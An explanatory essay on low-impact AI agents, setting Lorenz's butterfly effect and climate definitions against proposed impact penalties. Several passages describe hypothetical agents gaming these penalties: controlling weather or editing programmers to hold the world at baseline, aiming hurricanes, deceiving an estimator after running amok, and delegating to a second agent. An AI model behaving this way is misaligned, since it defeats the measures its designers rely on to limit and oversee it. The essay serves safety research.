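# Changing a chaotic trajectory without changing its statistics: weather, climate and low-impact AI agents

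## The butterfly-effect objection and the statistical reply

A low-impact agent is a hypothetical AI system that carries out one assigned task and otherwise leaves the world much as it would have been. Researchers in AI safety proposed the idea because even a modest goal can become dangerous when a very capable system pursues it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the goal "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet. A list of every harm the system must avoid would be long and would have gaps. A general instruction to have few side effects might be simpler and would cover harms that nobody thought of.

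Such an instruction needs a baseline to compare the agent's effects with, usually the null action, in which the agent does nothing or nobody ever switches it on. The designer then subtracts from the agent's score a penalty that grows with the difference between the world after the agent's act and the world after the null action. *Low impact*, a page on the reference site Arbital, uses the example of an agent told to paint all cars pink. If the penalty works, the agent would choose ordinary paint over self-replicating machines, which could do the job but go on replicating after the last car was done.

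Some natural systems, above all the weather, are chaotic. Any act, however small, eventually changes the weather, and most later events change with it, so no active agent can literally "leave everything else alone". The statistical reply is that the agent should preserve the probabilities of outside events but need not preserve their exact course, much as a butterfly may alter next month's weather without altering the climate. Whether this reply works depends on what chaos changes and what it leaves unchanged.

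### Chaotic systems

The state of a system is the full set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For the atmosphere, these are the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point. A trajectory is the sequence of states that the system passes through. In a deterministic system, the present state fixes all later ones. *Chaos at Fifty* (2013) contrasts this with the throw of a die, where more than one thing can happen next. Chaotic systems can be fully deterministic and still look random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered this around 1960 in a computer model of twelve variables, where rounding errors had effects he did not expect.

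What makes a system chaotic is that small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after a time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. When it is positive, the distance between them doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$ units of time.

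The difference between two trajectories can grow only so far. A system that loses energy to friction, as the atmosphere does, settles into a limited set of states, called an attractor, and keeps moving within it. Lorenz's best-known example dates from 1963, and *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) recounts how he got it by reducing a description of convection to three variables. Two trajectories that start close together on its attractor soon become unrelated, but both stay on the attractor. The statistical reply relies on the fact that a small disturbance can change a system's path without changing its range of states.

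Assigning probabilities in a deterministic system requires an ensemble, which is many copies of the system started from slightly different states. If it rains in Dhaka next Tuesday in 300 of 1,000 copies, the probability of rain there is 30 percent. The copies nearly agree at first, then spread out until the ensemble gives no better forecast than the long-run frequency of rain in that season. The time this takes is the prediction horizon.

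Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, the talk whose title gave the butterfly effect its name, estimated that small errors in the broad features of the weather double in about three days. Suppose a small act disturbs the weather by one billionth of the difference between two randomly chosen weather maps. A billion is about $2^{30}$, so the disturbance needs thirty doublings, or ninety days, to produce unrelated weather. A disturbance a thousand times smaller needs ten more doublings, or one more month.

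Ninety days is a rough figure. It may be too short, because growth slows as the differences become large. It may also be too long, because small errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less, and Lorenz thought they spread to the broad features after a day or so. The exponential formula holds only for very small differences, as Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and an error in small eddies spreads to eddies twice as large in about the time a small eddy takes to turn over. Because smaller eddies turn over faster, each halving of the eddy size at which the error starts adds only about 0.63 times as much delay as the halving before it, and the total delay never exceeds about 2.7 turnover times of the largest eddies. On this argument, which Lorenz made in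 another form in 1969, making a disturbance gentler barely delays its effect on the large eddies.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to low-impact agents starts from the fact that every act has physical effects elsewhere. Even a computer that only calculates moves electrons and gives off heat, and sealing it in a box weakens its influence without removing it. In Arbital's example, a twitching thumb creates gravitational ripples that eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy.

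Next, the atmosphere has to amplify that influence, which is an empirical question. Lorenz observed that nobody can run a controlled experiment on the weather, because whoever disturbs it never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Researchers instead compare pairs of computer simulations with slightly different starting states. Lorenz called the resulting evidence for instability overwhelming but did not call it proof. He had particular doubts about butterflies, whose influence might spread only in air that is already turbulent and might never cross the equator from Brazil to Texas.

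Valadão and colleagues tested a version of the literal butterfly effect in a simplified model of turbulence, which tracks motion at a range of sizes but not its location. They introduced a disturbance so small that viscosity damps it, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The disturbance first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. They conclude that a literal butterfly effect is "theoretically possible", though the disturbance may first become so small that the random thermal motion of molecules hides it. Even if the premise failed for butterflies, it would be hard to deny for AI agents, because a data centre heats the air for as long as it runs and people act on what an agent produces.

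Changes in the weather also affect people. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe how lifting a finger changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds and so leads to a child with different genes. A contributor to the 2019 discussion thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* reaches the same conclusion through waste heat, and also describes a more direct route in which people wait for a program to finish, set out at a different time, meet different people and have different children. Those children's actions cause further changes, so given enough time, a world with the agent switched on shares few particular events with a world without it.

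If the penalty measures distance between exact states, every act except the null action is about the same great distance from the baseline. Subtracting the same number from all these acts doesn't change their ranking, so the agent behaves as though it had no penalty. Arbital calls this failure "chaotic permissiveness". Since painting the cars will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, the agent incurs no extra penalty for arranging a hurricane in a convenient place or a lightning strike on a chosen target.

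Developers could easily miss the problem. An agent in training may have a small model of the world in which most acts leave most things unaffected, and the penalty then works as intended. As the model improves, it includes more of the real connections between things, until everything is connected to everything else and the penalty is about the same for every act. Arbital warns that this might not happen until the agent is too capable for anyone to shut down.

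A sufficiently powerful agent could also lower its penalty by controlling the weather, which may be worse. Suppose the temperature in one city on one day next year, well beyond the prediction horizon, has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the penalty is the expected squared difference between the actual temperature and the temperature under the null action. If the agent acts and then leaves the weather alone, the two temperatures are independent draws from the same distribution, and the penalty is $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. If the agent instead holds the city at its average temperature, only the null-action temperature varies, and the penalty halves to 25.

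Arbital lists such cases under "stasis incentives", and some involve much more than the weather. An agent might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done after the null action, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to the expected baseline. An agent with several tasks ahead of it might use the pink paint in the first round to quietly install a weather-control system. The system would come too late to undo the first round's disturbance, but it would prevent later acts from disturbing the weather.

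The incentive remains even if the world is described less finely. Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed coarse-graining, which means grouping together all worlds that agree on chosen variables and treating each group as one outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, replied in a comment that such a measure would end with the AI "deploying massive-scale nanotech" to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back onto its coarse-grained path. His objection is strong because chaos eventually changes large-scale events, such as which city floods and who wins a close election, and any useful list of variables would include such events. An agent that always chose the null action would avoid both failures, but it would be useless.

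### The statistical reply

The statistical reply is that an agent should leave the probabilities of events outside its task as they would be under the null action, even if it changes the exact course of those events.

Armstrong and Levinstein reach this point through an example about an election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they would not count it as high impact, because many small things could have changed the result of such a close election. They think only changes that someone could predict beforehand should count. If Alice had a 50 percent chance of winning with either breakfast, given all the information available to the agent when it chose, then the choice did not change her ex-ante odds. Naiff and Goel also want a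 measure of impact to register only predictable effects.

Comparing probabilities instead of exact states makes it possible to distinguish between acts. Ordinary painting changes the course of next year's weather but barely changes the chance of a hurricane over a given city, whereas steering a hurricane there raises that chance from a small number to nearly one. Penalizing changes in probabilities also reverses the incentive to control the weather. Holding a city at its average temperature every day would eliminate its heat waves and frosts, and such a large change in their probabilities would incur a large penalty.

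Arbital is wary of counting only foreseeable effects because an agent might then be free to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. This example is weaker against the statistical reply, since releasing poison raises the probability that people will be poisoned even when no particular victim can be foreseen. The underlying concern remains, however, because what counts as impact now depends on what somebody knows. The 2019 thread raises a related concern that an agent that is not penalized for butterfly effects may learn to cause them on purpose.

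### What Lorenz proposed in 1972

The core of the reply is four decades older than the debate about AI. On 29 December 1972, Lorenz gave a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science whose title asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Philip Merilees, who convened the session, supplied the title while Lorenz was abroad, according to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*. Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull. The text stayed unpublished until it appeared in his book *The Essence of Chaos*, as Lurie (2009) notes in *A Review and Demonstration of The Essence of Chaos*.

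Lorenz first said that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help to generate a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others, and so can the actions of more powerful creatures, including people. He added that if a flap can help to generate a tornado, it can equally well help to prevent one. He then proposed that, over the years, minuscule disturbances "neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of tornadoes and other weather events, and that the most they may do is "modify the sequences in which they occur". The statistical reply, applied to weather, is the same claim about disturbances caused by an AI agent.

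Lorenz only proposed that minuscule disturbances leave the frequency of tornadoes unchanged. The simulations he went on to describe bear on whether small disturbances change the sequence of events, but they did not measure whether frequencies stay the same. His remark that a flap could also prevent a tornado makes the proposal plausible but does not establish it, because flaps could cause tornadoes more often than they prevent them, or the reverse. The proposal also covers only minuscule disturbances. An agent that dams a river or clears a forest changes the conditions under which weather forms, and nothing in the talk implies that tornadoes would then be as frequent as before.

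Turning the proposal into an instruction for an agent requires deciding which variables it covers, whose probabilities it refers to, and over what period. The variables cannot be exact states of the world. As Armstrong and Levinstein note, a complete description of a world either includes the running agent or does not, so its probability is zero either when the agent runs or when it doesn't. Lorenz's variable was how often tornadoes occur, which leaves out where each one hits. People in a town that was hit might have chosen a variable that included location.

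The odds of an event also depend on what the observer knows. An agent that has aimed a lightning strike knows it is coming, while a forecaster without that knowledge gives it the same small chance as on any other day. The time period matters too, because Lorenz made his claim about frequencies "over the years". An act that shows up in tomorrow's forecast changes tomorrow's odds, even if the number of storms in the next decade stays the same.

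## How the reply is written as a penalty on an AI agent

To follow the statistical reply, an agent needs a number that grows as its acts move the probabilities of outside events away from what they would have been. Armstrong sketched several candidates in his 2012 post, and Armstrong and Levinstein later gave them a common form. The agent maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores success at the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact counts. They want $u$ to have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without difficulty. Without a bound, an agent could make up for any penalty by painting more cars.

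Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the agent on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it is blocked. Conditional probabilities don't depend on how likely the condition is, so the designers can make $X$ almost certain and still ask what the world would be like given $\neg X$. However, if the agent failed to start, its engineers would probably try again, and $\neg X$ would then describe a world where the agent starts a little late. Armstrong and Levinstein would also put the agent in a sealed room, to hide from outsiders whether it is running. Otherwise the news that it exists would change the world before it had done anything.

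### Billions of variables

Since no complete description of a world fits both $X$ and $\neg X$, the agent compares the cells of Armstrong's coarse-graining, each of which holds all the worlds that agree on a great many chosen variables. His 2012 suggestions included the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through each city and ticket prices for travelling circuses. The later paper lists the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and it calls for millions if not billions of such variables. If $V_w$ is the list of their values in world $w$, the penalty is

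$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The agent estimates how likely each cell is with and without itself, and $R$ is the largest gap it finds.

Nobody has to measure the variables or value them. Armstrong and Levinstein include them because an agent that took over the world would disturb many of them, and would struggle to keep the usual probabilities for billions of unrelated quantities. Designers have to leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the agent is running, such as its own electricity use. The whole country's electricity use can stay in if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. An extremely powerful agent could still seize control and then set every variable as it liked, so the penalty has to deter the first steps towards control.

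Air pressure in Dhaka is chaotic, and almost any act will change its value on a given day next year. The penalty for this stays small as long as the agent cannot predict the direction of the change, because its estimated probabilities are then nearly the same under $X$ and $\neg X$. In the election example, Alice's chance of winning is the same with either breakfast, so serving apricots adds nothing to $R$. If the winner were the only variable and the agent had learned that apricots raise her chance from 50 to 90 percent, serving them would add 0.4 to $R$.

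### Estimate first, then subtract

In 2012 Armstrong warned that the penalty works only if the agent first estimates the probability under $X$ and the probability under $\neg X$, and then takes the difference. If it estimates the size of the difference directly, the penalty fails because of chaos. His example was a hurricane that ends up somewhere else because the agent exists.

Suppose a hurricane will strike one of 100 equally likely places. Running the agent will certainly change where it strikes, but nobody can know where it would have struck or where it will strike now. If the agent estimates the probabilities before comparing them, each place has a probability of 1/100 under $X$ and 1/100 under $\neg X$. The gap between the two probabilities is zero for every place, so the gaps sum to zero.

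Now suppose the agent estimates the difference directly. It reasons that the hurricane will hit one particular place if the agent runs and another if it does not. The two outcomes differ by 1 at each of those places and by zero at the other 98, so the differences sum to 2 whichever two places they are. The expected difference is therefore 2, even though the agent has no idea where the hurricane will strike.

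The order matters most when the agent considers steering the hurricane to a target of its choice. Estimating first gives a gap of 0.99 at the target and 0.01 at each of the other 99 places, so the penalty is 1.98 for steering and zero for ordinary work. The expected difference also gives steering a penalty of 1.98, because one time in a hundred the hurricane would have struck the target anyway, but it gives ordinary work a penalty of 2. The agent is then penalized slightly less for aiming the hurricane than for leaving it alone.

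It is easy to write down the wrong order by accident. Naiff and Goel want only predictable effects to count, yet they illustrate the billion-variable measure with an expected distance between two lists of values, one from the agent's world and one from the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \Phi(s_t) - \Phi_t^b \rVert_\infty \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ lists the variables, and the double bars denote the largest difference in any one of them. If each variable records whether the hurricane hits a particular place, this distance is 1 whenever the hurricane hits a different place. They offer the formula only as one possible choice, but it has the same problem that comparing probabilities was supposed to fix.

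### Which distance between distributions

Taking the maximum over cells has a separate weakness, which Armstrong and Levinstein do not discuss. A calculation that is not in their paper brings it out. Let the world consist of 40 independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the agent fix 20 of them. Without the agent, each of the $2^{40}$ cells has probability $2^{-40}$. With the agent, the $2^{20}$ cells that agree with its choices have probability $2^{-20}$ each, and the rest have none. So

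$$R = 2^{-20} - 2^{-40} \approx 0.00000095,$$

or about one in a million, for an agent that has taken control of half the world.

Total variation distance gives a very different answer because it is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event, and an event can combine many cells. The event "all 20 bits have the values the agent chose" has probability 1 with the agent and $2^{-20}$ without it, so the distance is about 0.999999. Adding variables doesn't solve the problem with using the maximum over cells. An agent that fixed all but 20 of ten billion bits would still have an $R$ of about one in a million, because the 20 free bits spread the probability over a million cells. This undercuts Armstrong and Levinstein's hope that each extra variable makes the penalty harder to evade.

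Armstrong's 2012 version summed the gaps over all cells, which gives twice the total variation distance and so avoids the problem. But with billions of variables, it has the opposite problem. Suppose an agent's waste heat shifts each of a billion independent fair bits from a 50 percent chance of being 1 to a 50.01 percent chance. Nobody looking at a single bit would notice. But the average number of 1s rises by more than six standard deviations, so the total variation distance is about 0.998, close to its maximum of 1.

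Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

which is the average number of extra bits it takes to describe outcomes from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. If $P$ gives some probability to an outcome that $Q$ rules out, the divergence is infinite. For complete worlds this always happens, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, because the event $X$ has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other. They suggest bounded alternatives from the family of Bregman divergences but leave open whether these would work. Coarse-graining can make the divergence finite, but that does not make it a good guide to impact. The calculations below compare the measures on the two imaginary agents.

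| Measure | Agent fixes 20 of 40 fair bits | Agent shifts a billion fair bits from 50 to 50.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in one cell | 0.00000095 | practically 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.999999 | 0.998 |
| Divergence of agent's world from baseline | 20 bits | 29 bits |
| Largest gap in one variable | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The divergence is larger for the agent with the waste heat than for the one that controls half the world. Total variation distance is near its maximum for both agents, and the largest gap in one cell is near zero for both. The largest gap in one variable clearly separates them, but it is measured for each variable separately, so it would miss an agent that changed how variables move together.

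None of these distances accounts for how bad an outcome is. A comment on the post *domesticating reduced impact ais* points out that when the penalty is based on the overlap between distributions, $R$ can be low even if the agent has a small probability of a huge impact. The form of $U$ makes this worse. Armstrong and Levinstein say that $R$ has no upper limit, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\mu$ is 10. The agent will then accept any $R$ below 0.1 to complete its task, which could mean a nearly 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising $\mu$ to a million would rule out catastrophic risks above one in a million, but it would also rule out any plan that changed the odds of something harmless by that much.

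Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their means, variances and peaks. Without a powerful agent, the future is spread over many possibilities, while an agent that optimizes the world would concentrate it on a few. They admit that an agent might produce a distribution with a similar shape that describes a world arranged around its goal. For example, if 60 percent of hurricanes strike empty coast and 40 percent strike cities, an agent that swaps the two figures leaves the shape unchanged.

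### Whether anyone could tell that the agent existed

A different measure starts from a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace. If nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether this person existed, the person's impact was presumably very low. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the test to a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years after the agent's start:

$$R = \mathbb{E}'\left( \left| P(g \mid X, b) - P(g \mid \neg X, b) \right| \right).$$

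Here $b$ is background information from before $X$, and $g$ stands for events in the slice. $P$ is an ideal estimator with unlimited computing power, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the real agent's expectation, which includes the agent's guesses about what $P$ would conclude.

This is an expected absolute difference, the form that Armstrong warned against. Whether it brings back the chaos problem depends on how much information $b$ contains. If $b$ gave the exact state of every particle, $P$ would assign probability 1 to the place where the hurricane strikes with the agent, and likewise to the place where it strikes without the agent. The real agent would know that the two places differ but not what they are, and the expected difference would be 2 again. If $b$ contains only ordinary measurements, $P$ spreads its probability over the same 100 places in both cases. Its two probabilities are then nearly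 equal, so the agent averages differences close to zero.

The ideal estimator's limited information therefore protects the measure. Its computing power makes no difference, since, as AI Impacts argues, an arbitrarily intelligent AI could not predict what chaos prevents people from predicting. With Lorenz's doubling time of three days, an error doubles about 6,000 times in 50 years, so $b$ would need some 1,800 correct decimal places for every quantity. A slice three weeks ahead would be less safe, because the ideal estimator might forecast storms that the real agent cannot. The measure would then penalize the agent for differences that it knows exist but cannot foresee.

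An ideal estimator with access to the whole future slice might always be able to work backwards and detect the agent, however little the agent did. To prevent this, Armstrong made the future data slightly noisy in an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI*. In a deterministic universe, only the noise stops the estimator from reconstructing the past perfectly. A little noise should be enough, since small errors also grow when one runs a chaotic system backwards.

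Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to give the estimator a growing random sample of the future data. They define $R$ as the smallest fraction at which the evidence is expected to favour $X$ or $\neg X$ by more than ten to one. An agent that has reshaped the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample would reveal it. $R$ is therefore smaller when the impact is larger, and using it directly in $U = u - \mu R$ would reward the agent for having a larger impact. Replacing $R$ with $1 - R$ would give the intended penalty.

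The earlier post penalized the expected ratio of the probability of the future data given $X$ to their probability given $\neg X$. Arbital warns against any penalty with a denominator that can come close to zero, because an agent might then spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties. A commenter on the post also objected to the choice of date, since an agent could in principle run amok for 49 years and spend the last year tidying up. Armstrong answered that the agent would have to deceive an estimator cleverer than itself and overtake the light that had already left Earth. He also accepted the suggestion to check a longer period.

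### Making room for the task

A penalty on every change in probability would also apply to the changes the designers want. Even if the agent only answers a question correctly, people may report the answer, build more agents and write philosophy about them. Lowering $\mu$ until the agent does something useful might therefore take it straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that there is always a safe value of $\mu$ in between.

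They propose instead to exempt the agent's message, $O$, from the penalty:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|.$$

If the agent never starts ($\neg X$), a random generator produces the message, so the same text is still possible, though very unlikely. The penalty then covers everything the agent does except through the message. The message can still be very dangerous. A variation exempts a later announcement that the agent's advice was good. If the agent picks one of a thousand stocks and the announcement means that this stock beat all the others, a random pick would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The agent makes this outcome more likely, but the rest of the world should look as it would after a lucky guess.

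Some tasks have large effects by design, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein would divide the aiming between two agents. One computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. A laser with only one correct coordinate misses, so each agent counts its own contribution as low impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid. This works only while neither agent can detect that the other is running.

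### Penalties on lost or gained abilities

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers moved towards measuring what an agent remains able to do. Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested checking whether knowledge of $X$ changes the expected value of the future for any of a large set of utility functions. This correctly takes the expectations first and then subtracts one from the other. However, they also take the maximum over sets of additional facts, and the allowed facts must be limited. If one of them is that a hurricane hits Florida if and only if the agent runs, then anyone who knows $X$ can tell whether the hurricane hits Florida.

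Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. As Naiff and Goel set it out in their review, the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is the highest expected value of $\gamma^N$ that any course of action can achieve. $N$ is the number of steps needed, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. If $x$ is the state after the agent's act and $x_0$ is the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ states $y$:

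$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(x_0;y) - R(x;y)\}.$$

A simpler version measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state $x_0$. It fails in chaotic surroundings because no agent can return the atmosphere to an exact earlier course, so every act gets the maximum penalty of 1. Relative reachability gives losses close to zero, because almost no exact state of the atmosphere is reachable with or without the agent's act. Broad types of weather also add little to the penalty, because they are about equally reachable either way. If a type occurs on one day in a hundred whatever today's weather is, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day, its reachability is about 0.5 from any starting point.

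The chaos problem returns when weather does permanent damage. Suppose the agent's action shifts a hurricane so that it flattens one town instead of another. States in which the flattened town still stands are then unreachable in the agent's world but reachable in a single baseline world used for comparison. The formula counts only losses, so the spared town does not offset the penalty. Averaging reachability over the hurricane's possible paths before subtracting removes this accidental penalty.

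Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, does its averaging first. The designer gives the agent several auxiliary goals, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected success at goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and pursues that goal as well as it can from then on. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}.$$

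One auxiliary goal might be rain on a certain field on a certain day next year, and the chance of that might be 30 percent if the agent has no way to influence it. Painting a car disturbs the weather but leaves the chance at 30 percent, so the penalty is zero. Finishing a machine that can make it rain raises the chance to 100 percent, so the penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

That behaviour fits the statistical reply, but it depends on the agent being weak. An agent that could build the rain machine next week has a $Q$-value close to 1 even if it does nothing today, so building the machine today incurs almost no penalty. The penalty also measures changes in the agent's abilities, not in the odds of outside events. An act that raised the chance of a flood in a distant town from 1 percent to 50 percent would go unpenalized if the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals equally well afterwards.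 Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which the agent builds a second agent to act for it while its own abilities stay the same. A penalty on billions of outside variables would not have this loophole, because it would apply whichever agent changed them.

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, which researchers call the stepwise inaction baseline. Weather that the agent disturbed last month is then part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to undo the disturbance. If the comparison looks only one step ahead, small differences also have little time to grow. But harms that develop slowly need a longer comparison, and over a few months the particular storms will differ whatever the agent does. In longer comparisons, it therefore matters more that the agent makes an estimate for each case before subtracting one from the other.

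### Side-effect penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps much of this structure and applies it to narrower problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for an agent that imagines the results of an action before taking it. The penalty covers only negative effects on the environment, which the agent judges using its estimates of the values of the imagined situations. The agent therefore needs some idea of what is bad, a requirement the original low-impact proposals were meant to avoid.

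*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to choose $\mu$. Its method builds on attainable utility preservation but allows any scoring function in place of the $Q$-values. It also adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent operates instead of fixing it in advance, which addresses Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about tuning the weight by hand. The method has formal guarantees on how often the agent violates the limit, but not on how bad a single violation can be.

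*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents built on large language models, which do favours for one another and sometimes harm an absent team by doing so. When the experimenters penalized harmful favours, the share of "trap" favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5. The experimenters penalized a harm they had already identified, so the result is only weak evidence about a general penalty on impact. They also tried automatic error reports, including one that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible. Their results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

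The recent proposal most similar to the statistical reply is *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insuring AI agents. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of a listed external component, compared with the null action, and the agent alone cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. The components include financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the definition compares probabilities rather than particular outcomes. It largely excludes effects on the weather because it covers only the next step and the listed components. For example, it includes a payment that alters a ledger but not a storm that the agent's waste heat displaces months later.

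## What an unchanged climate means

The statistical reply compares a careful agent to a butterfly that changes next month's weather but not the climate. But climate scientists define "climate" in several ways, and under some definitions the butterfly does change it. Designers who want an agent to leave statistics unchanged therefore have to specify which ones.

### Weather, climate and two kinds of prediction

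Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, identified weather with the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant, and climate with the statistics of a collection of many such states. The collection can come from one trajectory or from an ensemble. Let $A$ be a set of states, such as all those in which it is raining in Dhaka. On one trajectory, the climate assigns to $A$ the share of time that the system spends there:

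$$\mu_T(A) = \frac{\text{time spent in } A \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } T}{T}.$$

In an ensemble, it assigns to $A$ the share of copies that are in $A$ at a given moment.

If $T$ is infinite, the climate by definition can never change. Lorenz wanted to be able to say that the climate had changed when centuries-old farmland turned into desert, so he chose a long but finite span. He thought there was no single correct length, since millennia matter for ice ages and decades for agriculture.

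Whether a difference counts as climate change depends on the length of the period over which the statistics are taken. *When Does Weather Become Climate*, an article in the Earth-science magazine Eos, defines climate change as a difference between the statistics of different periods, and climate variability as variation within one period. A thirty-year drought is therefore climate change if the reference period is thirty years, but climate variability if it is a thousand years.

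Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climatic prediction. In the first kind, forecasters start from the present state and predict how the coming statistics will differ from the usual ones, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. In the second, they predict how the statistics would differ under other external conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. The order in which the weather occurs doesn't matter for the second kind. Later writers often use "first kind" more broadly for any forecast from an initial state, as *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* does.

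Annan and Connolley (2005), in *Chaos and Climate*, illustrate the difference between weather and climate with a pot of boiling water. The position of the next bubble depends on the present state of the water, while the average temperature depends on conditions such as air pressure. It is about 100°C at normal pressure and about 90°C on a mountain 2,500 metres high. They also ran Lorenz's three-variable model from different starting states. The trajectories differed completely, but their long-run statistics were indistinguishable. The statistics shifted when they instead made a steady change to the number that represents heating.

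A one-off disturbance, such as a butterfly flapping its wings, changes only the state, so it can affect later odds only while the state helps to predict them. For day-to-day weather, Lorenz put that limit at a few weeks. For averages over a season or longer, the state may matter for much longer, because some parts of the climate system, such as sea-surface temperature and large ice sheets, change slowly. Lorenz remarked that a forecast of no new ice age within a century would almost surely be right. An agent that warmed a large patch of ocean once could therefore shift the odds for the following winter, even though no external condition had changed.

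The comparison also assumes that the system has only one climate to return to. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has only one stable set of infinitely long-term statistics, and intransitive if it has two or more. In an intransitive system, chance may decide which set prevails forever, and one small disturbance at the right moment could permanently change the long-run frequencies. Laboratory experiments with rotating fluids produced both types of behavior. Lorenz did not know which type the Earth is. He also described almost intransitive systems, where one set of statistics persists for a long time before another takes over, and mentioned a conjecture that glacial and interglacial climates are an example.

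### Five definitions and what an agent would have to preserve

In *On defining climate and climate change* (2016), the philosopher Charlotte Werndl tests five definitions of climate against five requirements. She asks that a definition apply to real data, classify different climates correctly, not depend on what people know, work for the past, present and future, and make mathematical sense. Three of the definitions are distributions over time, taken under constant external conditions, under conditions as they actually vary, or within one "regime" of varying conditions. The other two are ensemble distributions, one under constant conditions and one under the actual varying conditions. Werndl concludes that most of the definitions have serious problems and that the one based on regimes is the most promising.

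The ranking of climate definitions changes when they serve as instructions to an agent rather than as scientific definitions. Those that hold external conditions constant are a poor starting point for both purposes. In *Definitions of climate and climate change under varying external conditions* (2014), Werndl argues that such definitions may apply to nothing, because real conditions vary. An agent following one could only consult a model in which sunlight and greenhouse gases stayed fixed. If the time span is also infinite, the instruction allows almost any temporary damage. An agent could cause a thousand-year drought and still report an unchanged climate, because the drought would contribute nothing to an average over infinite time.

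A finite span under real conditions has the opposite fault. Suppose a river floods in one year out of ten, at random, and an agent disturbs the weather without changing those odds. The number of floods in the next 30 years with the agent and the number without it are independent draws from the same distribution, and they differ 83 percent of the time. An agent that had to preserve the 30-year record would therefore usually fail, whatever it did. The original objection to low-impact agents thus applies over decades as well as days.

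If a huge volcanic eruption falls in the middle of a 30-year span, the average over the whole span describes neither the climate before the eruption nor the climate after it. Splitting the span into regimes, with a new one wherever the pattern of external conditions changes, avoids this problem and works well for describing a record. But the floods within one regime still vary by chance, so an agent that disturbed the weather would still change the record.

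Ensembles remove the chance variation. With enough copies, the river floods in about 10 percent of them in 2060 whether or not the agent acts, and a drought that the agent caused would show up in the years when it occurred. But somebody has to choose the starting states of the copies, usually based on what they know. *On defining climate by means of an ensemble* (2025) therefore treats uniqueness as the most important requirement, since two research groups with the same model could otherwise arrive at two different climates. It initially proposes using an ensemble that has run long enough that its starting states no longer affect the distribution. The distribution then depends only on the system and its external conditions, and it can change from year to year as those conditions change.

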